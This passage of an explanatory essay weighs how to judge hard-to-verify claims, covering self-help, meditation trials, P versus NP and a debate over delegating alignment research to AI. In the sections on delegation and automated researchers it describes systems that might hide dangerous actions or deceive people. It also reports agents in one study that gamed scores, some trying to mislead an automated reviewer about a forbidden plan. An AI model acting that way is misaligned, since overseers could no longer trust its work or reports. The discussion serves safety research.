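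The critics also objected to the way Eby explained failures. One cited research in which up to half of the people who responded poorly to hypnosis responded well after training. Eby thought it extremely likely that the other half just needed different training. Another critic said psychoanalysts had defended themselves in the same way after about a thousand studies found their treatment no better than talking to a caring listener. Eby protested that he was only saying *some* method would work for each person, not defending any particular one.

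This changes the subject from whether an intervention works to whether the problem is solvable. No failed trial could count against Eby's claim that a method exists for everyone. The claim may be true, but it isn't a reason to buy the next course.

Eby made a stronger argument when he accused his critics of a double standard. They demanded proof before they would try a mental exercise, but they hadn't asked for proof that practising extreme rationality made their own lives better. When one of them pointed to agriculture and flight, he replied that everyone benefits from these through the work of a few, so they aren't evidence about how rationality affects the people who practise it. He also suspected that some people asked for evidence to avoid the risk of trying and failing. Still, caution can be sensible even when each trial is quick. Another member noted that if ten tricks each take a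 day to test, it is worth spending some time finding out which is most likely to work.

A good example of a claim that suits Eby's policy also came up in the argument. The author Martha Beck suggests that some people binge because they expect to be cut off from food, and that they should always keep treats within reach so that they feel no need to eat them now. A reader can recall whether past binges tended to come before long meetings, and take some cookies to the next one. A critic objected that this could harm people who eat whatever is in front of them, and asked how common such people are and how to recognise them. That would be useful to know, but such a reader will notice the problem fairly soon and can stop after gaining a little weight.

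### Meditation

Meditation is also easy to try, but much of what its teachers promise is subjective. Jeffery Martin, who created an online programme called the Finder's Course, claims that 65% of the people who finish it reach "fundamental well-being", his term for enlightenment. He designed the course by asking more than 1,000 people who said they had reached this state how they got there, in interviews that sometimes lasted as long as twelve hours. Students try a range of techniques for six weeks, then keep the ones that suit them.

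The interviews can't show that the techniques work, because Martin didn't also talk to people who used them without success. The 65% success rate excludes students who dropped out. If half did, the rate among those who started could be as low as a third. The students also rate themselves at the end of a course that has told them what to hope for, and there is no later survey to check whether the effect lasted.

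Before starting the course, one student publicly promised to write about it however it turned out. They didn't become enlightened, and a mood diary going back seven years showed no change beyond noise. They still recommended the course, because a week of loving-kindness meditation, an hour a day, seemed to have cured their impostor syndrome, the feeling of being a fraud at work. They rated their confidence at 3 out of 10 before the course, 9 while they were practising regularly, and 6.5 after they stopped. A friend who took the course at the same time hated the loving-kindness week.

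The diary isn't strong evidence against the cure, because one of the hardest periods of the student's life had changed its ratings by only 0.6 on a ten-point scale. The story is also more convincing than most testimonials, because the problem had lasted about nine years, several kinds of therapy had made no difference, and it then lifted within about a week. Nine years is about 470 weeks, so the method of Glasziou and colleagues, which counts the absence of any earlier recovery as half a recovery, would give a rate ratio of about 940 if this recovery were as easy to verify as the removal of a bead from a nose. It is harder to verify, because the student was the only judge of the result and probably remembers those nine years as more uniform than they were. It's reasonable to believe that something in that week helped this student, but the story is hardly any evidence for the 65%.

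Controlled trials have tested a more modest claim, that mindfulness training relieves anxiety and depression. A standard programme lasts eight weeks, with weekly classes, a day-long retreat and about 45 minutes of home practice on most days. *Meditation Programs for Psychological Stress and Well-being* (Goyal et al., 2014) pooled 47 trials and found effects of 0.22 to 0.38 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.23 to 0.30 for depression. With an effect of 0.3, a random person from the meditation group has about a 58% chance of doing better than one from the comparison group. If meditation had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

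The figure for antidepressants compared with a placebo is also about 0.3. But these figures depend heavily on the comparison. For cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, the figure for depression is 0.88 compared with people on a waiting list, but only 0.38 compared with people who get usual care or a non-specific treatment.

The figures for mindfulness are also probably too high. *Reporting of Positive Results in Randomized Controlled Trials of Mindfulness-Based Mental Health Interventions* (Coronado-Montoya et al., 2016) found that 108 of 124 published trials, or 87%, reported a positive result. Many of the trials were so small that they could miss a real effect by chance. Even if the true effect were 0.55, well above what Goyal and colleagues found, only about 68 should have come out positive. Some unsuccessful trials were probably never published. Of 21 trials registered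 in advance, 13 were still unpublished 30 months after they ended. None of the 21 registrations specified which measurement would decide whether the treatment had worked, so the researchers could pick one later.

Pooling the published trials doesn't remove this kind of bias. In *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Preregistered Multiple-Laboratory Replication Projects*, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019) compared meta-analyses of 15 psychology findings with large, preregistered replications of the same findings. The effect sizes differed significantly in 12 of the 15 cases, and those in the meta-analyses were about three times as large. If the same is true of mindfulness, a reported effect of 0.3 would really be about 0.1, and the 58% chance would be about 53%.

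In 20 trials that compared meditation programmes with a known treatment, there was no significant difference, so these trials don't show that other treatments are better. But the trials averaged only 37 people per group, so even if one treatment had been better by 0.3, a typical trial would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. It's also unclear how much this applies to someone who uses an app for ten minutes a day, since the programmes Goyal and colleagues looked at involved 7.5 to 78 hours of training.

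Someone who distrusts by default would be right to dismiss the 65%, but perhaps a little too skeptical of mindfulness as a mild treatment for anxiety. Someone who tries it for a month risks little, but can't learn much about an effect of 0.1 or even 0.3, because ordinary ups and downs would hide it. Self-experiment can only find large effects, like the one the student reported, so a person has to rely on trials, even biased ones, to learn about small effects.

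### Track records, theories and by-products

A teacher with hundreds of clients could detect effects that no single client can, but few seem to try. A critic of "inner work", a loose term for coaching, therapy and meditation meant to improve people's lives, went through practitioners' published testimonials. One organisation had more than 200 on a single page, and with an AI model's help the critic found two that described a specific change. In one, a husband said his wife slept better, and in the other, a chief executive gave the work some credit for quadrupling revenue. Most of the rest were about how intense the experience was or how kind the teacher was. The testimonials for about 15 other practitioners also described almost no specific changes.

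The clients may still have benefited, since many people write a testimonial soon after a retreat, when they can only report how it felt. But a practitioner whose clients had changed their lives would have an obvious reason to contact them a year later and publish their answers. The Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, contacted its participants after a year, and one sceptic who considers it the best of its kind still calls the results middling.

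Eby offered a different guarantee. He agreed with each client on what would count as success in a session, and charged nothing if they didn't achieve it. The coach loses the fee when a session fails, which should keep out some of the worst methods. But the client pays before anyone knows whether the change will last.

In *Feed the spinoff heuristic!*, Shulman (2012) applies a similar test to whole academic fields. Most people can't check the claims of physicists and chemists, but they can see that their fields produce useful technology. For an unfamiliar field, Shulman asks what practical results it should have produced if its knowledge were real, whether those results exist, and what might explain their absence.

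Shulman developed the idea in response to Daryl Bem, a psychologist who had reported that students could guess with 53% accuracy where an erotic picture was going to appear. If this were true, Shulman says, he would rerun the experiment before companies announced their earnings and let the market's reaction determine where the picture appeared. An accuracy of 53% would be enough to be useful, because if 750 people guessed independently, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. Anyone without money to invest could first publish encrypted predictions to build a track record. People have claimed to beat casinos with such powers, but according to Shulman the claims always faded without anyone making real money.

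Some less exotic fields do better. Psychology has produced a treatment for phobias, and armed forces have used intelligence tests to cut accidents and training costs. Research in finance led to index funds, which have outperformed managed funds, and governments have used auction theory to sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of radio spectrum. These successes are good evidence that the fields contain some real knowledge, but much weaker evidence for any particular claim. A psychologist's theory of creativity can be wrong even though the treatment for phobias works.

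The absence of a useful by-product is stronger evidence against a field if real knowledge would probably have produced one. Suppose a field with real knowledge had an 80% chance of producing something useful by now, and a field without any had a 5% chance. If nothing has appeared, the odds that the knowledge is real fall to about a fifth of what they were. Nobody expects ancient history to yield a product, so the lack of one is almost no evidence against it. The by-product also has to be easier to check than the field itself. Homeopathic remedies sell well, but their sales show only that people believe in them.

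Theories are also a form of indirect evidence, and a theory can seem strong because it is vague. One test is to ask a friend to look up three claims about how people behave, at least one of them false. If the theory explains all three equally well, it doesn't help tell true claims from false ones. Brain scans add little to the evidence that meditation relieves anxiety, though enthusiasts often cite changes in them. Head movement, breathing and heart rate can distort the scans, and people who learn a musical instrument show similar changes.

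### Investigating bed nets from the ground up

If the indirect evidence isn't good enough, a listener can go back to the original evidence. One of the founders of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, calls this a "minimal-trust investigation". The investigator stops relying on other people's judgement and works through the arguments on both sides, ideally until they can keep up with the experts on one narrow question. In an early example, GiveWell investigated the claim that insecticide-treated nets are a cheap and effective way to prevent malaria.

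The investigator first read the whole Cochrane review on the subject and many of the studies it cited, some of which were old and hard to track down. It was still unclear whether the nets charities hand out today work as well as the nets in those studies, because mosquitoes can develop resistance to the insecticide and some families may not use their nets or may stop using them. A new trial could measure the effect directly, but the review's author told GiveWell that no ethics committee was likely to allow one, since almost everyone in the field already believed that nets save lives.

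The investigator ended up with many doubts about the details, but thought the usual case for nets held up pretty well. This was an exception at GiveWell, where most investigations of this kind left much more doubt. Another researcher did a similar investigation of a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs, and was much less convinced. He puts little trust in older studies whose own authors admit they had too few participants, so even someone who reads everything still has to judge how often such studies are right.

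The work on nets took at least dozens of hours, and possibly hundreds, spread over years. At 100 hours per claim, someone who spent 2,000 hours a year on nothing else would check 20 claims a year. The founder who coined the term says that 99% of what he believes still rests on trust. Some checks are much smaller. Finding out whether a person really said what a critic accuses them of saying can take less than an hour.

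The large investigations also help the founder decide whom to trust. The founder investigates a small part of a subject thoroughly, looks for people who reason well about that part, then trusts them on the rest. This can go wrong, because a newcomer may misunderstand the part they studied, and an excellent expert may never have looked at it closely. But it takes only one investigation per subject instead of one per claim.

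### When each policy fails

Distrust by default fails when waiting does harm and better evidence isn't coming. A health minister who refused to buy bed nets without a new trial would probably never get one, and children would catch malaria in the meantime. The minister can doubt the size of the effect and still buy the nets, because they are cheap and a death from malaria is a very large loss. Distrust by default works better for a $10,000 retreat with twenty competitors, because a buyer who says no loses little.

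Trying something oneself fails as a test when the effect is small or slow, as with a pill for ageing, or when a failure could do serious damage before anyone notices it. It also fails when the thing being tested can deceive the tester. A company can test how many words its speech-recognition software gets right before selling it. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* points out that such a trial is less informative about whether a system is hiding dangerous actions, because a system that hides them well would also pass.

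Indirect evidence fails when it has too little connection to the claim. In 2011, some members of LessWrong proposed online poker as a test of whether studying one's own biases improves decisions, since winnings are an objective measure. But winnings also depend on luck and poker knowledge, and someone would still have to show that better players make better decisions elsewhere. Experience can mislead in a similar way. A therapist who has practised for thirty years without contacting any former clients knows how people feel when they leave, but has no record of how they are a year later.

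## Is checking a solution easier than finding one?

People who can't solve a problem can often still recognise a solution. Someone who has given up on a Sudoku puzzle can check a friend's completed grid in a minute. If most problems are like this, people can hand difficult work to strangers or AI systems and keep only what passes inspection. But if many important problems have solutions that are hard to check, people who delegate will sometimes accept bad work without knowing it. Much of the disagreement about hard-to-verify claims is over how common such problems are and how bad the mistakes would be.

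### Answers that are easy to recognise

Computer science has an exact version of the idea. As Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, theorists ask how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size of the problem, *n*. They call the method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^*n*. Roughly speaking, the class P contains the problems that an efficient method can solve. NP contains the problems for which an efficient method can recognise a correct solution, even if nobody knows how to find one quickly.

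Factoring is a standard example. Recovering two large numbers from their product is so slow with known methods that much of the internet's encryption relies on the difficulty, but checking a proposed pair takes one quick multiplication. Every problem in P is also in NP, and nearly all theorists assume that NP contains other problems too, though nobody has proved it. Aaronson compares P equaling NP to a world where anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

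The definition requires an easy check only when the answer is yes. If some setting of a logical formula's variables makes the formula true, a person who knows the setting can prove it by plugging in the values. If no setting does, no known method always gives a short proof, and trying every setting is impractical for large formulas. Similarly, one example is enough to prove that a plan has a flaw, but proving that it has none is like proving that no setting makes the formula true.

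The blog post *The NP genie* (Aaronson, 2018) applies the idea loosely to real questions. Aaronson imagines a genie that answers in at most 1,000 characters, and only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would convince any competent person who looked at it, so nobody has to trust the genie. If it can't answer, no such evidence exists. Aaronson would consider asking where the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 is, where to point a radio telescope to get irrefutable evidence of alien life, or how to prove a famous conjecture, in enough detail for experts to fill in the rest. A reader suggested asking which charitable programmes would do the most good in a large randomised trial, which would be expensive but possible to check.

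Other readers found questions where the genie is less useful. Aaronson's own list included the location of the Ark of the Covenant, and one reader asked how anyone who dug it up could tell it was the Ark. Another pointed out that a genie asked to solve climate change can only find a plan that people will *expect* to work. He suggested then asking whether any argument would convince people that the plan is terrible. Even so, he thought a genie with bad intentions was far more likely to make the world worse than better.

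### Christiano's case for delegation

Paul Christiano thinks that checking is much easier than finding in almost every area of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that they would never have had. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains their observations far more easily than they could have invented it. Someone who doesn't know how to build a chip can still find out whether a new one is any good by running programs on it. Christiano concedes that the evidence is less objective for fields such as philosophy and AI alignment, but he thinks checking is much easier than finding there too.

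If he is right, people could delegate much of alignment research to AI systems. Researchers who could never have invented a way to make the next generation of AI safe might still recognize one among a hundred proposals. *LLM verification* includes a simple economic model of this situation, in which easy checking is more valuable to someone with more ideas to sort through.

Some proposals may be impossible to evaluate, but Christiano argues that people can reject those. A customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches tall can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler. Similarly, no general method can tell whether every program will eventually stop, but a customer who needs a program that stops can reject any that doesn't obviously do so.

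A cleverer supplier could hide a flaw in work that looks fine, so Christiano would use other AI systems as critics. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy, since somebody can carry out the attack if necessary. He looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. The person in charge would then only have to judge the critics' specific claims.

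### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth thinks people get the wrong impression from NP about whether checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Theorists put a problem in NP because its solutions are easy to check, so NP is weak evidence about problems in general. He thinks everyday experience is similarly selective, because people tend to outsource the work they can check.

He also doubts that pointing out flaws is enough. A program is secure only if *no* input breaks it, and a critic that finds nothing may have missed something. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing a hidden flaw, and an AI critic finds 90% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the critic reports nothing, the chance of a flaw is still about 9%. The 90% figure is also hard to establish, because nobody can count the flaws that every critic missed.

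Wentworth argues that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. He says hardly anyone would feel qualified to review a paper if the penalty for missing an error were execution. Christiano replied that nobody would feel qualified to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work. But reviewers can miss errors even in mathematics, where the standard of proof is unusually clear. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error.

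Non-experts also don't know what to ask. Someone who pays for an app can see whether the buttons work, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could modify it next year. Wentworth says he has often got a sore neck at his desk, and only later worked out that the chair and screen made him hold his head at an awkward angle. In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, he claims that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find a defect that makes his life worse and would be worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects alignment work from AI systems to have the same kind of unnoticed defects.

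### The air conditioner

Wentworth's main example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of a window, but that air comes from the room, so warm air leaks in to replace it. A second hose lets the machine use outside air to carry the heat away. Buyers feel the cold air from the front of the machine but may not notice the warm air leaking in across the room.

Wentworth argues that experts don't reliably protect buyers from this. *Preregistration*, his plan for testing the machine, notes that 80% of an official American efficiency rating is based on conditions where it is only 3°F warmer outside than in the room. A leak matters little in such mild weather. A popular review site also seems to have measured temperatures only three and six feet from the machine, where the leak would be hard to detect.

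In 2022, Wentworth ran his own air conditioner with and without a second, cardboard hose. He predicted that the second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures by at least 50%, and probably by about 100%. Christiano predicted 33% to 43%. As Wentworth reports in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, the actual increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% on high.

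The measure turned out to be poor. Even with the machine off, the room was 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool, so the machine did not cause most of the difference. Wentworth then compared the room's temperature with what it had been when the machine was off. With the fan on high, one hose cooled it by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. But he admits that he chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the choice affects the result. Subtracting 13.1°F from the original differences would make two hoses only 1.6 times as good as one on high, and 1.3 times as good on low.

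A replacement hose costs about $20 and the air conditioner $300 to $500, so Wentworth still thinks buyers who understood the problem would pay for a second hose. An engineer who had brought other products to market disagreed. Shops already sell both single-hose and dual-hose models, and the single-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is all that many buyers want.

The experiment supports Wentworth's view in a way he didn't intend. Two intelligent people knew exactly which defect to look for and agreed in advance how to measure it, and their measurement still mostly failed to detect it. But buying even a mediocre air conditioner is still far easier than building one.

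### Why "easier" may not be enough

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised this last point in a comment on *My AI model delta*. Christiano claims that checking is easier than finding, but Wentworth had argued against the claim that checking is *easy*. Hidden defects in a refrigerator count against Christiano's claim only if designing a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Mark Xu also thinks checking is typically easier. He said Wentworth had misdescribed the views of Christiano, who thinks it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job. Xu added that Wentworth had shown that some properties are hard to verify, but wrote as though all the important ones were.

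Wentworth replied that if people will die unless an AI system has a certain property, and they can't verify that property, then they can't safely delegate the job of aligning the system, even if they can easily check everything else. His candidates for such a property include whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it will build another AI system, and whether it understands words such as "human" and "dead" as people do when it meets unfamiliar situations.

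This is a good answer, because "easier" only compares two amounts of effort. If finding a safe design took 1,000 years of work and checking it took 100, checking would be ten times easier and still too slow for anyone who needed the design in five years. For ordinary work, the comparison is often enough. A company can tolerate a few bugs in its app because customers will complain and programmers will fix them, but it couldn't rely on this if the first bug destroyed the company.

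The dispute depends partly on whether people would get a second chance. Christiano expects AI to develop gradually enough for people to learn from weaker systems. Xu thinks people could test for simple kinds of deception, learn how often a training method produces deceptive systems, and stop using the method if necessary. Wentworth thinks repeated attempts won't help with problems that people don't notice. One participant in the discussion guessed that Xu would give selecting against deception more than a 30% chance of working, and that Wentworth would give it less than 5%.

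Shah also argued that delegation makes sense even if checking is hard. Suppose people have built an AI system twice as smart as they are, and must now align one that is four times as smart. If they have aligned the first system, its help can only improve their chances. If they have failed to align it, further research by humans alone probably wouldn't have saved them. This argument assumes that AI advances steadily and that these people can't slow it down. It supports asking for the AI system's help, but doesn't give them a reason to believe its answer.

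Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that believing the answer could be a serious mistake even if the system isn't trying to sabotage anything. When developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, the systems learn to avoid errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss. The systems may also make mistakes that no human would make and no reviewer thinks to look for.

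Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining evidence from several papers. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI system is safe, and each conclusion is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds of safety by 2^10, or about 1,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. Suppose also that if it is false, the papers would favour safety whether or not the system is safe. Then together they multiply the odds by only about 10. The overall conclusion can therefore be badly overconfident even if no single paper contains a mistake. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training.

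### What automated researchers have done

AI systems can already do some alignment research when people have a good way to score the results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents research how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to fix in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. The paper's first version had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

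For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could see each other's results. The score on each test was the share of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance that the method closed:

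share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

For each failure, Chen and colleagues scored a method by the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on three to five tests. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that one further test existed.

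For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on this hidden test. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in conversations with Petri, an automated auditing tool. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, because when the agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

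For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

The comparison favored the agents because the humans couldn't test their ideas and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence for the value of many attempts with quick feedback than for the quality of the agents' ideas. Still,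 agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

This should probably not move someone who is undecided between Christiano and Wentworth very far. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public tests for them already existed, and Wentworth accepts that people can delegate work when they can check the result, so both views predict success. The hidden test and the audits count against a more pessimistic view, that AI researchers would merely learn to game whatever they were scored on. But the test and audits measured the same ten kinds of behaviour that the agents were trying to fix. A failure that nobody has thought of has no test, and one that appears only after days of work would be slow to test for.

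Some agents tried to game the scores. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In most of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reports came from a flagged attempt. Like the agents, the monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots, and the true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

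In a further experiment, closer to the situation that worries Wentworth, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on Petri, an alignment audit. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was optimising for the Petri score, so there was no independent check like the hidden test in the main study.

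### What would settle it

Christiano has asked for examples of flaws that remain hard to recognise after somebody has pointed them out. People could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how common they are. Wentworth replied that the lack of known examples proves little, since people wouldn't notice such flaws even if they were common. Christiano answered that people could look at cases where there is another way to learn the truth. For example, if an expert says a program has a security hole and nobody can follow the explanation, the expert can demonstrate the hole by breaking into the program.

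Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would test more of the process. One team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. Other experiments would use tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or research questions whose answers were published only after the AI system's training data ended. In each case somebody knows the right answer, so the experimenters can count how often the checkers are wrong.

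The results would favour Christiano's view if the checkers caught nearly all the errors and kept doing so as the systems hiding them became more capable. They would favour Wentworth's if the catch rate fell, or if the checkers often failed to understand correct accusations. The exact rate would matter a great deal, because a safety argument may contain several errors. If it contains ten, and checkers have an independent 90% chance of catching each one, they have only a 35% chance of catching them all. Raising the chance for each error to 99.9% raises the chance of catching all ten to 99%.

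Someone could also test Wentworth's claim about household goods by picking fifty objects at random, researching each one thoroughly, and counting the defects that the owner would have paid to avoid. Wentworth agrees that this would work but says it would be very costly. The test would only show how often buyers miss defects, and Christiano could accept a high number because the buyers still couldn't have made the goods themselves.

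An experiment with planted errors can only include errors that a person or AI system has thought of. A high catch rate would be good evidence that people can safely delegate research where the likely mistakes resemble the planted ones. It would be weaker evidence about a system that deceives people in a way nobody has imagined, and one such case would be enough for Wentworth's argument.

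## The case that a problem with no known barrier is probably solvable

Christiano and Wentworth disagree about whether people could recognise a safe design for an AI system, but such a design may not exist. Nobody has shown that one does, or found a barrier that rules it out. Treatments for ageing and many unproved theorems are in the same position. Some people find this fairly hopeful, for different reasons. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge. Christiano argues that few problems in computer science are both possible and extremely hard. Others argue that if a problem is far beyond us, somebody should be able to explain why.

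### Deutsch's dichotomy

Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who pioneered the theory of quantum computing, made his argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The blog post *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes the main passage. Deutsch considers every conceivable transformation of physical objects. Some, such as sending a message faster than light, never happen because the laws of physics forbid them. Some, such as hydrogen collecting into stars, happen by themselves. Others happen only where the necessary knowledge exists, either in genes, as when trees turn air and water into more trees, or in brains, as when people turn raw materials into radio telescopes.

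He then argues by contradiction that there are no other possibilities:

1. Suppose no law of nature forbids a certain transformation, but no technology could ever achieve it, whatever anyone knew.
2. This permanent failure would be a regularity in nature that people could test.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation would itself be a law of nature, or a consequence of one.
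5. So the laws of nature forbid the transformation after all, which contradicts the first step.

Some things might never happen, though for no deep reason. Perhaps nobody will ever build a full-size Eiffel Tower out of chocolate. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, answers this objection by saying that this would be an accident. A lack of money or knowledge would only be what he calls a parochial obstacle. An obstacle amounts to a law of nature only if it would remain no matter what anyone knew.

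More exactly, the paper calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. Making cars counts as possible even if a factory makes some faulty ones, as long as nothing in physics stops engineers from reducing the faults further and further. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) uses the same definition and allows no third option between possible and impossible.

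The claim that every regularity has an explanation is the easiest step to doubt. Barnum's (2012) review describes Deutsch's conclusions as often sweeping, and gives as an example the inference from this claim to the conclusion that problems are solvable. If some regularities were brute facts, a transformation might always fail without any explanation. But physicists would probably call such a regularity a law anyway, so the argument would still hold.

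Deutsch's claim survives because "forbidden by the laws of nature" includes every consequence of those laws, even those nobody has worked out. Suppose something about human cells makes it impossible to keep a person alive for 300 years. This would follow from physics and chemistry, so Deutsch would have to class a 300-year life as forbidden, even if biologists had no idea that it was. His argument shows that any permanent obstacle is a law of nature or a consequence of one, but not that we would know about it.

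Deutsch also thinks the laws of physics forbid most conceivable transformations. Someone who picked one at random and knew nothing else about it should therefore expect it to be impossible. People don't pick their problems at random, though, and some problems come with encouraging evidence, such as the drugs that lengthen the lives of laboratory animals. That evidence, rather than the dichotomy, justifies optimism about those problems.

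Deutsch says that disputes over what is possible, such as those about controlled fusion, immortality and quantum computers, have so far had more to do with intuition than with science. He holds that a valid argument that a task is impossible has to rest on a law of nature. When nobody knows how to do the task, an argument that it is possible has to rest on a general principle about which tasks must be possible, so not knowing of a barrier isn't enough.

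One principle he conjectures is that a chain of possible tasks is itself possible, provided each task leaves things in a suitable state for the next. If doctors could in principle repair every kind of damage that ageing causes, and each repair left the patient fit for the next, then they could in principle keep the patient in good repair. This would be a real argument that ageing is treatable, but someone would first have to show that each repair is possible and that the list of damage is complete.

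Deutsch also doesn't provide a basis for the word "probably", because he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in rejecting induction and doesn't think that science works by raising the probability of theories. Barnum considers this view deeply problematic if it means that evidence can't make a general statement more likely.

### What the dichotomy leaves out

Deutsch's dichotomy does apply to tasks with deadlines and budgets, since the passage in his book covers any transformation "to be performed in a given time with given resources". The 2012 paper gives an example in which cost is the whole question. Suppose someone wants to turn a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold, using energy of at most *E*. The extra mass has to come from the energy, so the task is impossible if

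E < (M − m)c²

where *c* is the speed of light. Making a gram of gold from half a gram of hydrogen would take at least 12.5 million kilowatt-hours, and Deutsch presumes that no machine could get close to this limit. A line on a graph that separates the possible versions of the task from the impossible ones is therefore also a graph of the minimum cost.

But the time limit applies to people who already have the knowledge, not to the search for it. Someone who knows the 20-digit code to a safe can open it in ten seconds, so opening it that fast is achievable in Deutsch's sense, even though a machine that tried a billion codes a second could take more than 3,000 years to find the right one.

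Deutsch calls a task together with its preliminaries, such as building the machine and obtaining the resources, the "pharaonic" version, after the biblical pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks. A government deciding whether to fund research on ageing needs to know about the pharaonic version, in which the largest cost may be finding out what to build. It could ask whether today's scientists, starting from today's knowledge, can find a treatment by 2040. Knowing that a treatment is possible "given the right knowledge" doesn't help answer that question, because the scientists still have to find that knowledge.

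*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic essay, raises the worry that the dichotomy is a tautology, since people who know how to solve a problem obviously know how to solve it. It replies that Deutsch is really claiming that the laws of physics set the only barriers to knowledge. He argues that if one part of the world were unknowable, it would affect the parts we do know, and we couldn't explain those either. For example, if nobody could ever understand gravity, nobody could fully explain why an apple falls. He also thinks people are "universal explainers", who can in principle create any explanation because they can always add more memory and computing speed.

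Critics reply that people who can explain many things can't necessarily explain everything, because brains are finite and people can't correct blind spots they don't know they have. Even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand anything, they might need a million years.

Deutsch separates this claim from forecasting. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told Horgan that he uses "optimism" for the view that all evils, including war, are due to a lack of knowledge, and that reason and science can supply that knowledge. He added that he was *also* optimistic in the sense of expecting progress to continue. Someone could accept the dichotomy and still expect no treatment for ageing in the next thousand years.

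The dichotomy is more useful as a reply to pessimists who say that physics permits a cure for ageing but that we will never achieve one. If Deutsch is right, they must either claim that some law of nature, perhaps an unknown one, prevents a cure, or admit that the obstacles are a matter of knowledge, wealth and luck.

### Christiano's prior on algorithmic problems

Christiano's argument is about how much work problems take, so it bears more directly on whether a problem is tractable. He made it in August 2019 in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that was interviewing people who were relatively optimistic about AI safety. He imagined generating algorithms problems at random. In an algorithms problem, the goal is to find a method a computer can use to do a precisely defined task, such as finding the shortest route through a network within a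 certain number of steps.

Christiano said that many random problems of this kind would be impossible. Of the possible ones, a lot could be solved with a year of effort, and a lot of the rest with ten or a hundred years. He thought it would be rare for a problem to take a huge amount of effort when nobody could prove it impossible, and that this would be rarer the cleaner the problem was.

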